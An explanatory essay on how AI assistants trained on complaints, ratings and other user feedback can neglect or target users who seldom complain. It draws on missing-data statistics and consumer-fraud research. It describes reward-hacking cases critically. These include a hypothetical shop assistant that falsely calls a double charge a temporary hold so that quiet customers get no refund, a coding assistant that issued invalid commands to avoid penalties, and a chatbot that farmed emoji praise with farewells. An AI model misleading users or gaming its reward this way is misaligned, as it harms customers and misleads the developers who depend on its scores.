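# Learning from complaints when some users rarely complain

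## Complaints as a training signal, and what is missing from them

Companies that run chatbots, automated customer service and similar AI systems tune them on users' reactions. Some of these reactions are complaints in the broad sense of negative feedback that users give on their own initiative, such as a formal complaint, a refund request, a one-star rating or a click on the thumbs-down button. Complaints cost little to collect, and they come from people who live with the results. But people complain only if they notice that something has gone wrong and take the trouble to say so, and harmed people differ a good deal in how likely they are to do either. It is an open question whether a system trained on complaints merely fails to improve for people who stay quiet or learns to treat them worse because they stay quiet.

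### A support assistant and its score

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers and scores each conversation, deducting points for a later complaint or a refund and giving full marks otherwise. The shop charges a customer twice for a lamp. When she asks about it, the assistant wrongly tells her that the second charge is a temporary hold that will disappear. She may believe this, or she may doubt it but have no time to argue. Either way, she doesn't complain and gets no refund, so the conversation scores slightly higher than one in which the assistant corrected the error and the shop refunded her.

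The example is invented, but Intercom's billing rules come close to it. Intercom sells a support assistant called Fin to other businesses and charges them $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if she leaves without asking for anything further, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution". The rules explicitly include a customer who is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, so the business pays for that conversation too. Two safeguards depend on the customer showing or saying something. The business pays nothing if Fin detects her frustration and hands her to a human, and Intercom removes the charge if she returns to the same conversation for more help.

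Outcomes like these are also used in training. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained the model behind Fin, which was handling over two million conversations a week, on real resolution outcomes. It did not specify whether a silent exit counted as a success in that training, but it mentioned that the model also learned to recognise customers who were still frustrated. For a later version, Fin's product page reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, the stricter of the two counts.

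Participants in the study *Feedback by Design* (2026) often failed to correct a chatbot once it had gone off course, and their most common strategy was to end the conversation. One participant found it hard to explain why a response was wrong.

### How feedback becomes behaviour

A policy is a system's rule for choosing a response in each situation. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, which makes some replies to a conversation likely and others unlikely. A reward is a number that scores a response. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for raising that number by trial and error. The policy produces responses, and a program scores them and adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. If the reward goes up whenever complaints go down, training will favour anything that reduces complaints, whether or not it improves the service.

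People cannot score every response a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model to do it for them. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which uses people's past reactions to predict what reward a new response deserves. They then train the policy, the model that produces the responses, to maximize this predicted reward, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The policy can therefore earn reward from any mistake in the reward model.

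Traditional RLHF relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) argues that annotators' judgments may not match what ordinary users care about, and describes work at Meta that trained on users' reactions as well. Developers also have commercial reasons to do this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that user feedback costs the developer nothing and that satisfied users come back. But annotators are paid to rate whichever responses the company picks, while users choose whether to rate a response and usually don't.

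Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's assistant, and added it to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users gave hearts to roughly 0.1% of messages, but training on this rare signal still changed the model's behavior substantially. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight collected 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and too much weight also produced replies that kept ending in lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

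*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant that is trained on rewards derived from its users' responses, with a new version released as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users of the retrained model sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. On its own, that drop could mean that users were happier or that they had given up on complaining. But the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining, rose by 2.28%, and this makes it more likely that users were happier.

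### Three ways for data to be missing

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains each one using the example of a weighing scale.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if each has the same chance of going missing. For example, a scale's battery might die by chance, leaving some objects unweighed. Values are missing at random (MAR), a rather misleading name, if the chance differs between groups but is equal within each group, and the record shows which group every value belongs to. For example, the scale might fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, with the surface recorded each time. Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything in the record. For example, the scale might fail more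 often under heavy objects. The average of the recorded weights is then too low, and nothing in the record shows by how much.

Complaints are used to learn whether a conversation harmed the user. An honest complaint records a harm, but the absence of one could mean either that nothing went wrong or that something did and the user kept quiet. Thumbs-up clicks don't resolve this ambiguity, because they are also rare and a user can be pleased with an answer that harmed her.

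Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data, where a "positive" is any case that has the property of interest. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field by Bekker and Davis (2018), gives the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Someone with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy, or may have diabetes and never have seen a doctor about it.

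Sorting users into groups by how readily they complain does not reduce the problem to the milder MAR kind, because within a group the chance of a blank record still depends on whether the user was harmed, which is the missing value. Suppose every harmed user in a group has the same 50% chance of complaining. A harmed user then leaves a blank record half the time, and an unharmed user always does. Bekker and Davis make this point about the most convenient assumption in their field, that the labelled cases are a random draw from the positives. Even under that assumption, labels are missing completely at random only among the positives, and there is no complete list of the positives.

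In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Cisco engineers Morandi and Viswanathan classify thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on deployed language models as missing not at random (MNAR), because dissatisfied users are more likely to click. They cite a deployment where the raw ratings put quality at 34% and the corrected estimate was 83%. The raw average makes a system look worse than it is because it includes only people who clicked. Dividing complaints by all users creates the opposite error, because it counts everyone who kept quiet as satisfied.

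Users can have many problems that they don't complain about. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 65 clicks on the dislike button and 199 complaints typed into the conversation, compared with 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a request and 4,773 in which a user rephrased one. People also repeat requests when nothing has gone wrong, and these users had volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical. Still, if only one repeat in ten followed a real failure, such failures would outnumber the dislike clicks by about sixteen to one.

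### Two groups of users

A small example shows what happens when people differ in how readily they complain. A hypothetical service has 1,000 users. When it harms them, 900 complain half the time and the other 100 complain 5% of the time, perhaps because they notice the harm one time in five and, when they notice, speak up one time in four. A user's complaint propensity is the chance of noticing a harm multiplied by the chance of then speaking up. Silent users are those with a low complaint propensity, whatever the reason. The service harms 10% of each group.

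| | 900 other users | 100 silent users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 90 | 10 |
| Expected complaints | 45 | 0.5 |
| Harmed users who don't complain | 45 | 9.5 |
| Complaints per 100 users | 5 | 0.5 |

The service harms one in ten users in both groups, but anyone who reads complaint rates as harm rates will conclude that it treats the silent group ten times better. About 60% of the time, the silent group will make no complaints. If the service harmed all 100 silent users, it could expect five complaints from them, the same complaint rate as among the other 900 users when it harms one in ten of them.

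Collecting more complaints of the same kind doesn't help separate the harm rate from the complaint propensity. The complaint rate in a group is the product of the two, and a record of complaints contains only that product. A complaint rate of 0.5% could mean that 10% of users were harmed and 5% of those complained, or that 1% were harmed and half of those complained. With ten million users, the company would know the complaint rate very precisely but still not know which explanation was correct.

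Differences in how often users complain are a worse problem than undercounting. If all 1,000 users complained half the time, the company would see half the harm, but it could still tell which of two versions of its assistant does more harm. Bekker and Davis state the general result that if every positive has the same chance of being labeled, ranking cases by their chance of a label also ranks them by their chance of being positive. This is no longer guaranteed when some positives are more likely to be labeled than others. For example, a version of the assistant that moved harm from the 900 users to the 100 who complain less would look like an improvement.

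The example also assumes that every complaint is honest. Real customers sometimes ask for refunds they aren't owed, and a handful of false complaints would far outnumber the half a complaint expected from the silent group.

### Neglect and targeting

Training on such complaints can leave silent users worse off than others in two ways. The first is neglect, which happens when training gets too few complaints from silent users to improve their treatment. Suppose the shop's assistant misreads two clauses of the returns policy, one that matters mostly to the 900 and one that matters mostly to the 100. The first mistake brings in a steady stream of complaints, and training removes it. The second brings in a complaint every few months and remains. The 900 now get better service than the 100, although nobody's service has become worse.

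The second is targeting, in which the policy treats silent or gameable users worse because doing so raises its reward. (Gameable users are people who can be led to give positive feedback by treatment that harms them.) To do this, the policy needs a cue, which is anything it can observe about a user that correlates with how likely they are to complain. The cue might be an apology in the customer's first message or the language she writes in. Suppose that refusing refunds improves the assistant's score, and that customers who write apologetically seldom complain about a refusal. Training could then produce a policy that refunds the curt customer and refuses the apologetic one on the same claim. This only requires that certain wordings go together with refusals that don't lower the reward, so it can happen without anyone at the shop intending it and without the policy having any concept of a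 silent user. Whether the reward favours such a policy depends on how much a harm raises the reward and how much a complaint lowers it.

Silent users fare worse under both neglect and targeting, so the two can look alike when outcomes are measured only once. Comparing outcomes before and after training is more informative, because neglect leaves silent users roughly where they were, while targeting makes their treatment worse as the reward rises. This comparison still isn't conclusive, because training can accidentally worsen performance in areas the training signal doesn't cover.

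Jackson and colleagues saw something like targeting, but of tasks rather than people. Their training at first discarded every example in which the coding assistant had issued an invalid command, so those examples were never penalized. The assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in live use, describes a problem with cues. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed so much between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that reward models could detect the kind of conversation instead of assessing the reply. After a failed experiment, the chatbot team stopped training directly on these models and used them only as one score among several for ranking candidate replies.

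### Silent, vulnerable and gameable users

Discussions of harm from AI systems often conflate three groups that only partly overlap. Users who rarely complain are not necessarily badly off. For example, a busy executive who never checks her statements is unlikely to complain about a wrong charge of four dollars, but the charge does her no real harm.

Vulnerable users are more exposed to harm or less able to protect themselves from it. A pensioner is vulnerable, for example, if a double charge would make him miss a rent payment. He isn't necessarily silent, and if he phones the shop whenever something looks odd, a system tuned on complaints will get plenty of signal from him. The worry is vulnerable users who don't complain, because the system gets no such signal when they are harmed.

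The term "gameable" comes from Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users included people talking to a chatbot therapist. Some of these users depended heavily on the chatbot, wanted to go back to a harmful habit such as drug use, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Harm to a silent user goes unrecorded, but harm to a gameable user is recorded as praise, which directly rewards the policy for it. A user can be both silent and gameable. The lamp buyer is silent if she lets the second charge go, and she is also gameable if she believes the story about the temporary hold and gives the assistant five stars for it.

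## Which harmed people complain

Consumer researchers have long believed that vulnerable people complain less. Andreasen and Manning wrote in *The Dissatisfaction and Complaining Behavior of Vulnerable Consumers* (1990) that such people often have more to lose from a bad purchase but seem less likely to do anything about it. Later evidence supports this for some groups but not others. Most of this evidence concerns consumer fraud in the United States, where agencies collect millions of complaints a year and law-enforcement cases sometimes produce a list of the victims.

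### From harm to complaint

A harmed customer complains only if she notices the harm, blames the company and not herself, knows where to complain, expects complaining to do some good, and thinks it worth her time. If she had an 80% chance of getting past each of these five steps, she would complain about a third of the time. If her chance of noticing were only 10% and the others stayed at 80%, she would complain 4% of the time, and even a perfect complaints procedure couldn't raise that above 10%.

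*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) describes why some harmed people never complain. Raval is an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. Some fraud victims never check the bank statement that shows the charge. Others have bought a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Someone who takes a herbal supplement may credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway. People who lose money in a pyramid scheme may blame their own lack of ability, although the scheme's structure guarantees that nearly everyone loses. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as medical or legal advice, is also a credence good.

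People often seem not to notice that they have been harmed. In 2022 AARP, an American organisation for older people, followed up with 890 people who had told an earlier survey about paying money in situations that were frauds, though the survey hadn't called them that. When asked directly, 81% said they had not lost money to a scam, and older people were especially likely to say this. Some may have forgotten or been too embarrassed to say, so 81% is best read as an upper limit on the share who hadn't noticed.

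People also complain more about harms that are easy to see. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, combined three surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Of people billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61% complained to someone other than family and friends, as did 58% of people who paid for a product that never arrived. Less than 20% of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair did, perhaps because customers who don't know how to fix a computer can't easily tell whether a repair worked.

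Some people notice that they have been harmed but don't complain. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, quotes a report to Congress in which the FTC listed possible reasons why Black and Latino consumers might not report fraud. They may distrust the government, not know where to complain, doubt that it would make a difference, or worry about their immigration status. Staying silent because of that doubt can cost people money. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) examined nearly two million complaints to the federal financial regulator and found an average payout of $1,470 for each successful one.

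Complaining takes time, and it is hard to guess whom this deters. A well-paid person's hour is worth more, and a retired person has more hours to spare, but someone struggling to pay for food or rent may have more urgent things to do than dispute a forty-dollar charge.

A thumbs-down button in a chat window lets users complain in almost no time, without having to find the right office. It doesn't help users who haven't noticed the harm, or who blame a bad answer on their own phrasing. Users may also expect less from a click than from a formal complaint, since a click seldom brings a refund or a reply.

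### Complaints per head

Published complaint counts are hard to interpret because they depend on both how much harm occurs and how willing people are to complain. The University at Buffalo (2025) reported that communities where most residents are people of colour filed far more complaints with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal financial regulator, than mostly white communities did. Banks may treat these communities worse, or their residents may be more willing to complain. Some complaints also don't come from harmed consumers. The CFPB (2026) received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, and it says in its annual report that credit-repair firms and others are misusing the process.

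Garrett and Toumanoff (2010), in *Are Consumers Disadvantaged or Vulnerable?*, tested the old belief about vulnerable consumers. They compared census figures for 163 zip codes (postal areas) in south-eastern Wisconsin with the number of complaints per adult, using 24,153 complaints made to the Better Business Bureau, a private body that takes complaints about companies. Complaint rates were higher in richer areas and in areas with more high-school graduates, but showed no clear link to residents' age or the share of college graduates. In a press release, *Unhappy customers* (2010), Garrett said that education, age and minority status were "not strongly linked" to complaining. This understates the result for race, because complaint rates rose significantly with the Black share of the population.

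Garrett and Toumanoff suggested that income might be the real cause of differences that earlier researchers had attributed to age, education or race. They thought the complaint rate might have been higher in Black areas because Black consumers had become more assertive, or because businesses had kept serving them badly. They couldn't tell which, because their data didn't show who had a reason to complain.

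Even large complaint counts can understate harm in areas where victims complain less readily. In a 2019 paper, Raval analysed 7.1 million complaints from Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints to the FTC, the BBB, the CFPB and other bodies. He estimated that, other things being equal, an all-Black area makes 14% more complaints to the FTC than an area with no Black residents, 63% more to the BBB and 273% more to the CFPB. For fraud complaints from all sources together, the estimate was only 7% more. After adjusting for how readily victims in each area complain, he estimated that the all-Black area had 161% more fraud.

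### Complaints per victim

To make that adjustment, Raval needed to know how many victims each area had. He found nine law-enforcement cases in which he could treat every customer as a victim. For each case, the FTC had the company's customer records and a list of people who had complained. The cases involved products and services ranging from spyware and herbal supplements to business coaching. He then matched the zip codes of victims and complainants to census figures.

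Complaint rates varied greatly between cases. In one case, over 12 million victims lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and there were 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. In another, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each on a business opportunity, and there were 143.8 complaints per 1,000 victims.

The Platinum case, a fraud on people applying for payday loans, shows how complaints alone can understate the harm to some communities. Residents of zip codes with a Black majority made 42% more complaints per head about Platinum than the national average, but the victim lists show that these zip codes had 185% more victims per head. A victim there was therefore half as likely to complain as the average victim nationally.

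Raval then modelled all nine cases together, holding income, education, age and other characteristics of the areas constant. His model separates each characteristic's effect on the victim rate from its effect on the complaint rate, so it can estimate how complaints per victim change. He estimated that an all-Black area would have 61% fewer complaints per victim than an area with no Black residents, and that an all-Hispanic area would have 43% fewer than an area with no Hispanic residents.

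When Raval analysed the nine cases separately, complaints per victim fell with the Black share in eight cases, by 49% to 88%, and with the Hispanic share in seven, by 38% to 73%. The estimates were statistically significant in six cases for the Black share and five for the Hispanic share. Areas with twice the median income had 31% more complaints per victim. Raval couldn't rule out that age and college education had no effect.

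These estimates are for areas and may not hold for individuals. Raval knew where victims lived but not their race, so white victims in heavily Black areas could in principle account for some of the fall. The comparison between 0% and 100% Black is also extreme, since half of Americans live in zip codes where less than 5% of residents are Black, and very few live in one that is close to all-Black. By Raval's formula, complaints per victim would be about 38% lower in a zip code that is 50% Black than in one with no Black residents.

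### Information or trust

Raval concluded that a lack of information, about the fraud or about where to report it, does not explain why victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas complain less. If it did, Raval reasoned, the gap should shrink when people lose thousands of dollars, since they can hardly overlook the loss and have a strong reason to find out where to complain. The gap instead grew for the Black share of an area, with complaints per victim falling by 52% in cases with small losses and by 80% in those with large losses. For the Hispanic share the fall did shrink, from 76% to 47%, but it remained substantial.

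This test is weaker than it looks, because someone who loses a lot of money will notice the loss but may not blame the seller. All three large-loss cases involved business opportunities or business coaching, and someone whose new business fails can easily blame herself, much as Raval later observed of people in pyramid schemes.

Raval's other possible explanation was trust. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 39% of white respondents agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government doesn't seem to explain the gap in complaints, because Black and Hispanic respondents trusted government administrators at least as much as white respondents did, and the gap also appeared in complaints to the BBB, which is private. As the Black share rose, complaints per victim fell by 82% for government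 agencies and 51% for the BBB. In the one large case with a balanced mix of both kinds of complaint, the figures were closer, at 70% and 63%, so the larger overall difference may not reflect distrust of government.

The remaining explanation is that people feel more generally excluded and doubt that a complaint will change anything or benefit a community like theirs. Raval calls the evidence for this limited. He had no measure of trust for the victims in his cases, so the main evidence for this explanation is that the others failed.

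He did find, unexpectedly, that the relationship between an area's Hispanic share and its complaints depended on how many immigrants lived there. Where immigrants made up 10% of residents, complaints per victim fell by 57% as the Hispanic share went from 0% to 100%. Where immigrants made up half of residents, complaints per victim rose by 52% over the same range. Areas with many speakers of other languages showed a similar reversal. The estimates are imprecise, partly because heavily Hispanic areas also tend to have many immigrants, but they count against the assumption that people who speak little English are less likely to complain.

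### Duplicate reports and victim surveys

Researchers seldom have a list of victims. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) showed how to measure reporting rates without one for problems that several people can see, such as a fallen tree in the street. The first report establishes that the tree is down. From then until the city inspects it, the number of further reports per day measures how readily people in that area report. Suppose ten fallen trees wait a total of 50 days between first report and inspection, and people send five further reports in that time. The reporting rate is then 0.1 per tree per day, so a fallen tree in that area goes unreported for ten days on average. Liu and colleagues also proved that researchers can't estimate this rate from the reports alone if they discard duplicates.

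In New York, people in downtown Manhattan reported problems with street trees about three times as fast as people in Queens, even after Liu and colleagues allowed for the kind of problem. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. The results for income and race agree with Raval's, despite a completely different method. But reporting was also faster in denser areas, where more people walk past any given tree, so part of the gap may not be due to differences in willingness to report. The method also doesn't work for private conversations between a customer and a support assistant, because the customer is the only witness.

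Surveys can include victims who never complained to anyone. In the FTC surveys that Anderson combined, victims had complained to someone beyond family and friends in about 45% of incidents, a share that barely changed between 2005 and 2017. About 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Only 4.8% complained to the BBB or a government body, so Raval's results concern a small and unusually persistent minority of complainers. A thumbs-down or a refund request is more like a complaint to the seller, and the users who send one may differ from the complainers Raval studied.

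Anderson found that more educated victims were more likely to complain and that Latinos were less likely to. Overall, differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant, and neither was the relationship with age. These findings don't necessarily contradict Raval's, because Anderson looked mostly at complaints to sellers and banks, where Black victims may be as ready to complain as anyone else. A survey can also miss a real difference if it includes too few people from a group.

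Surveys can also miss people who haven't noticed that they were defrauded. AARP (2026) found that 25% of fraud victims had reported the crime to local police, while only 1.5% of the victims in Anderson's data had complained to any local authority. Behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much, so the surveys probably counted different people as victims, since anyone who describes herself as a victim of fraud has already noticed it.

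### Older people

The evidence about age is the most contradictory. AARP reports that its interviewers phoned 2,232 people in 2010, including 723 fraud victims. These victims came from law-enforcement lists, so the interviewers could check whether they acknowledged a fraud that had really happened. According to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011), 37% of victims over 55 acknowledged the fraud, compared with 56% of younger victims. Only 25% of the older victims had reported it to an authority, compared with 44% of the younger ones.

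These figures also suggest why older victims report fraud less often. If everyone who had reported the fraud also acknowledged it to the interviewer, then about 68% of the older victims who acknowledged it had reported it, compared with about 79% of the younger ones. Most of the gap in reporting between the age groups would then come from older victims not recognising the fraud or not admitting to it, and less from a reluctance to report. But older and younger victims may have fallen for different kinds of fraud, and the kind of fraud strongly affects whether people complain.

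An earlier survey by the FTC (2004) likewise found that younger victims complained more than older ones, and women more than men. But neither Anderson nor Raval found a clear relationship with age among victims, and in Raval's counts, residents of an area with a median age of 55 make 50% more complaints per head than residents of one with a median age of 25. Some of these extra complaints may come from people who spotted a scam before losing money. DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, found that among people who file fraud reports, older adults are less likely than those aged 30 and under to say they lost money.

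Older people reported about $2.4 billion in fraud losses for 2024, but how much they left unreported is very uncertain. The FTC's estimates of the true total range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on assumptions about under-reporting, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*.

*Examining persistent inequities in financial complaint resolution for older Americans and veterans* (Sun, He and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how often companies responded on time to 1.27 million complaints made to the CFPB from 2014 to 2022. In every year, service members, a group that includes veterans, were less likely to get a timely response, by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. Older adults were 0.5 points more likely to get one at the start of the period and 0.6 points less likely by the end.

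These gaps are small. The Washington Times (2026) estimates that the 2022 gap amounts to about 65 additional late responses among 10,788 complaints from older adults. Late responses were rare for everyone that year, but about twice as common for older adults (1.2% compared with 0.6%). Someone who has waited longer for an answer might reasonably expect less from the next complaint, though the study didn't test this.

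In *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice*, Gruet quotes Kejriwal as arguing that the real disparity is larger because the people worst affected never file. Kejriwal says a homeless person who loses money to fraud is not going to submit a complaint to the CFPB. This is plausible, but a database of complaints can't confirm it.

### Where the old belief holds

The evidence that vulnerable people rarely complain is strongest for victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas, when the complaint would go to an agency or the BBB. The high complaint counts from Black areas don't contradict this, because those areas also had far more victims in several of Raval's cases. Individual survey answers also support the claim for Hispanic victims, although areas with many immigrants may be an exception. Raval's victim lists, the Wisconsin complaints and the New York tree reports all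 suggest that people in lower-income areas complain less too. The evidence on education is mixed. Older people as a group don't consistently complain less, though they may be less likely to recognise or admit that someone has cheated them.

Whether people complain seems to depend more on what happened to them than on who they are. Raval's estimate of complaints per victim differs by a factor of about 2.6 between an area with no Black residents and an all-Black one, and by a factor of about 400 between the frauds at the two ends of his list. Much of that larger difference probably reflects the size of the loss. A person's tendency to complain therefore varies with the problem. The same customer may complain at once about a lamp that never arrives but say nothing about bad advice that costs her more.

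## How silence is scored in training

Most conversations end without a complaint or thanks, and a developer must decide how to score that silence before a training program can use them. Developers can count silence as a success, count it as a failure, leave silent conversations out, or use a reward model to predict how the customer would have reacted. This choice can lead the same assistant, with the same customers, to treat silent users quite differently.

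### One misleading answer

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has overcharged all 1,000 of its customers, and each of them asks the assistant about it. The assistant can admit the mistake, which leads to a refund, or falsely say that the extra charge is a temporary hold. Of the customers who get the correct answer, 20% click thumbs-up and nobody complains. Of those who get the misleading answer, 10% believe it and click thumbs-up. Among the 100 silent users, 5% complain about the misleading answer, as do half of the other 900, and everyone else says nothing. A thumbs-up scores 1, and a complaint scores 0 whatever happens afterwards.

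The average score of each answer then depends on what the developer does with silence:

| Treatment of silence | Correct answer | Misleading answer, 900 other users | Misleading answer, 100 silent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as success (1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Counts as failure (0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Filled in by a reward model that can't tell the groups apart | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
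| Filled in by a reward model that can | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Both reward models were trained only on data from customers who reacted, so the score they predict is the share of reactions that are thumbs-up. The table has no row for dropping silent conversations because a dropped conversation gets no score.

The correct answer scores higher in every row, so the scoring doesn't yet favour misleading anyone. But suppose the shop also deducts 0.2 for the refund that follows a correct answer. If silence counts as success, the correct answer now scores 0.8, misleading one of the 900 scores 0.5, and misleading a silent user scores 0.95. The highest-scoring policy therefore gives the 900 the correct answer and misleads the 100, provided it has a cue that tells them apart. Without one, misleading everyone would average about 0.55, which is less than the 0.8 for answering correctly.

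If silence counts as failure, the same deduction reduces the correct answer's score to zero, and misleading everybody scores best. Under either reward model, the correct answer still scores best for everybody. These outcomes depend on the invented numbers; with a deduction of 0.4, for instance, the reward model that recognises silent users would give misleading them a higher score too.

### Silence as success

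Without the refund deduction, counting silence as success would lead only to neglect of silent users. Replacing the misleading answer with the correct one raises the score by 0.5 for each of the 900 but by only 0.05 for each silent user, so the incentive to fix the problem is a tenth as large for silent users. If another part of the score rewards the misleading answer, that 0.05 is the only incentive against giving it to a silent user.

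Customer service departments have long used measures of this kind, such as the deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human agent. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* points out that a customer who gives up on a frustrating chatbot counts as deflected. It recommends measuring resolutions instead, but warns that vendors define "resolved" so differently that reported rates can vary by 20 to 30 percentage points.

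In one situation, Intercom's definition of a resolution includes customers who asked for more help. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a business can have Fin collect information before a human takes over. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving that information, the conversation still counts as resolved, and the business pays for it.

Intercom cancels the charge if customers return to the same conversation, but they might phone or start a new chat instead. People on Intercom's forum have noticed this. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) asks whether any team tracks these customers. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) asks Intercom to report customers who open a new conversation soon after a supposed resolution. It adds that even a customer who confirmed an answer may later discover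 that it was wrong.

Counting silence as success also makes improvements hard to interpret. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), a large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Intercom switched to its own model. Better answers probably explain much of the increase, but the rate would also rise if more players gave up without complaining.

### Silence as failure

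Meta's experiment with heart emojis used the opposite rule. Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not, so a satisfied user who moved on without leaving a heart counted the same as one the assistant had misled. Hearts were so rare that always predicting "no heart" would have been right 99.9% of the time, so the training set over-represented them. They made up 10% of its million examples, but the other 900,000 still counted as failures.

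Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. For all three, they put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on the judgments of paid annotators. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in the live test.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
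| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The other 998,720 replies got no heart, and the heart count doesn't measure whether they became better or worse. The helpfulness score does cover such replies, and it fell by about 16%.

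The extra goodbyes arose because people who gave hearts often did so as they were leaving. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The reward model picked up this pattern, and the assistant learned to produce farewells. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

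Counting silence as failure also penalises good answers that users rarely praise. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, which helped only a little, and then relied on the safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, presumably because users often can't tell them apart.

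When only praise earns reward, complaints and silence score the same, so a policy gains nothing by finding people who don't complain. Its reward depends on how readily people give praise, and someone who never complains may still give hearts freely. People who neither praise nor complain have almost no influence on training. In the live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already given the most hearts. This suggests the training mostly improved what heart-givers already enjoyed, though a breakdown by type of use can't show how individual quiet users fared. Under this praise-only rule, a policy can gain reward by harming gameable users, whether or not they ever complain.

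Han and colleagues did have a reason to trust hearts. Among new users, a first-day share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. Hearts therefore seem to be linked to something lasting, although people can also keep returning to an assistant that misleads them.

### Suggestions that nobody accepts

Code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, usually treat silence as failure too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

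Cursor's code completion tool, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. The policy should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

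This works well if everyone presses Tab when a suggestion is useful. But a programmer might read the suggestions and usually type the code herself, pressing Tab for only one useful suggestion in five. Even a suggestion certain to be useful to her would then have only a 20% chance of acceptance. If the policy could recognise her from the way she works, it would learn to show her nothing. That would be a clear case of neglect, although missing a code suggestion is hardly a serious harm.

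After training on a more complicated version of this reward, the tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers would probably have ignored most of the missing suggestions, but it's impossible to tell from the totals whether some programmers lost suggestions they had been reading.

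### When the same silence is good and bad

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* project improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, click thumbs-down, give a heart, write feedback, or send another message within ten minutes. For each model, the training label was 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not.

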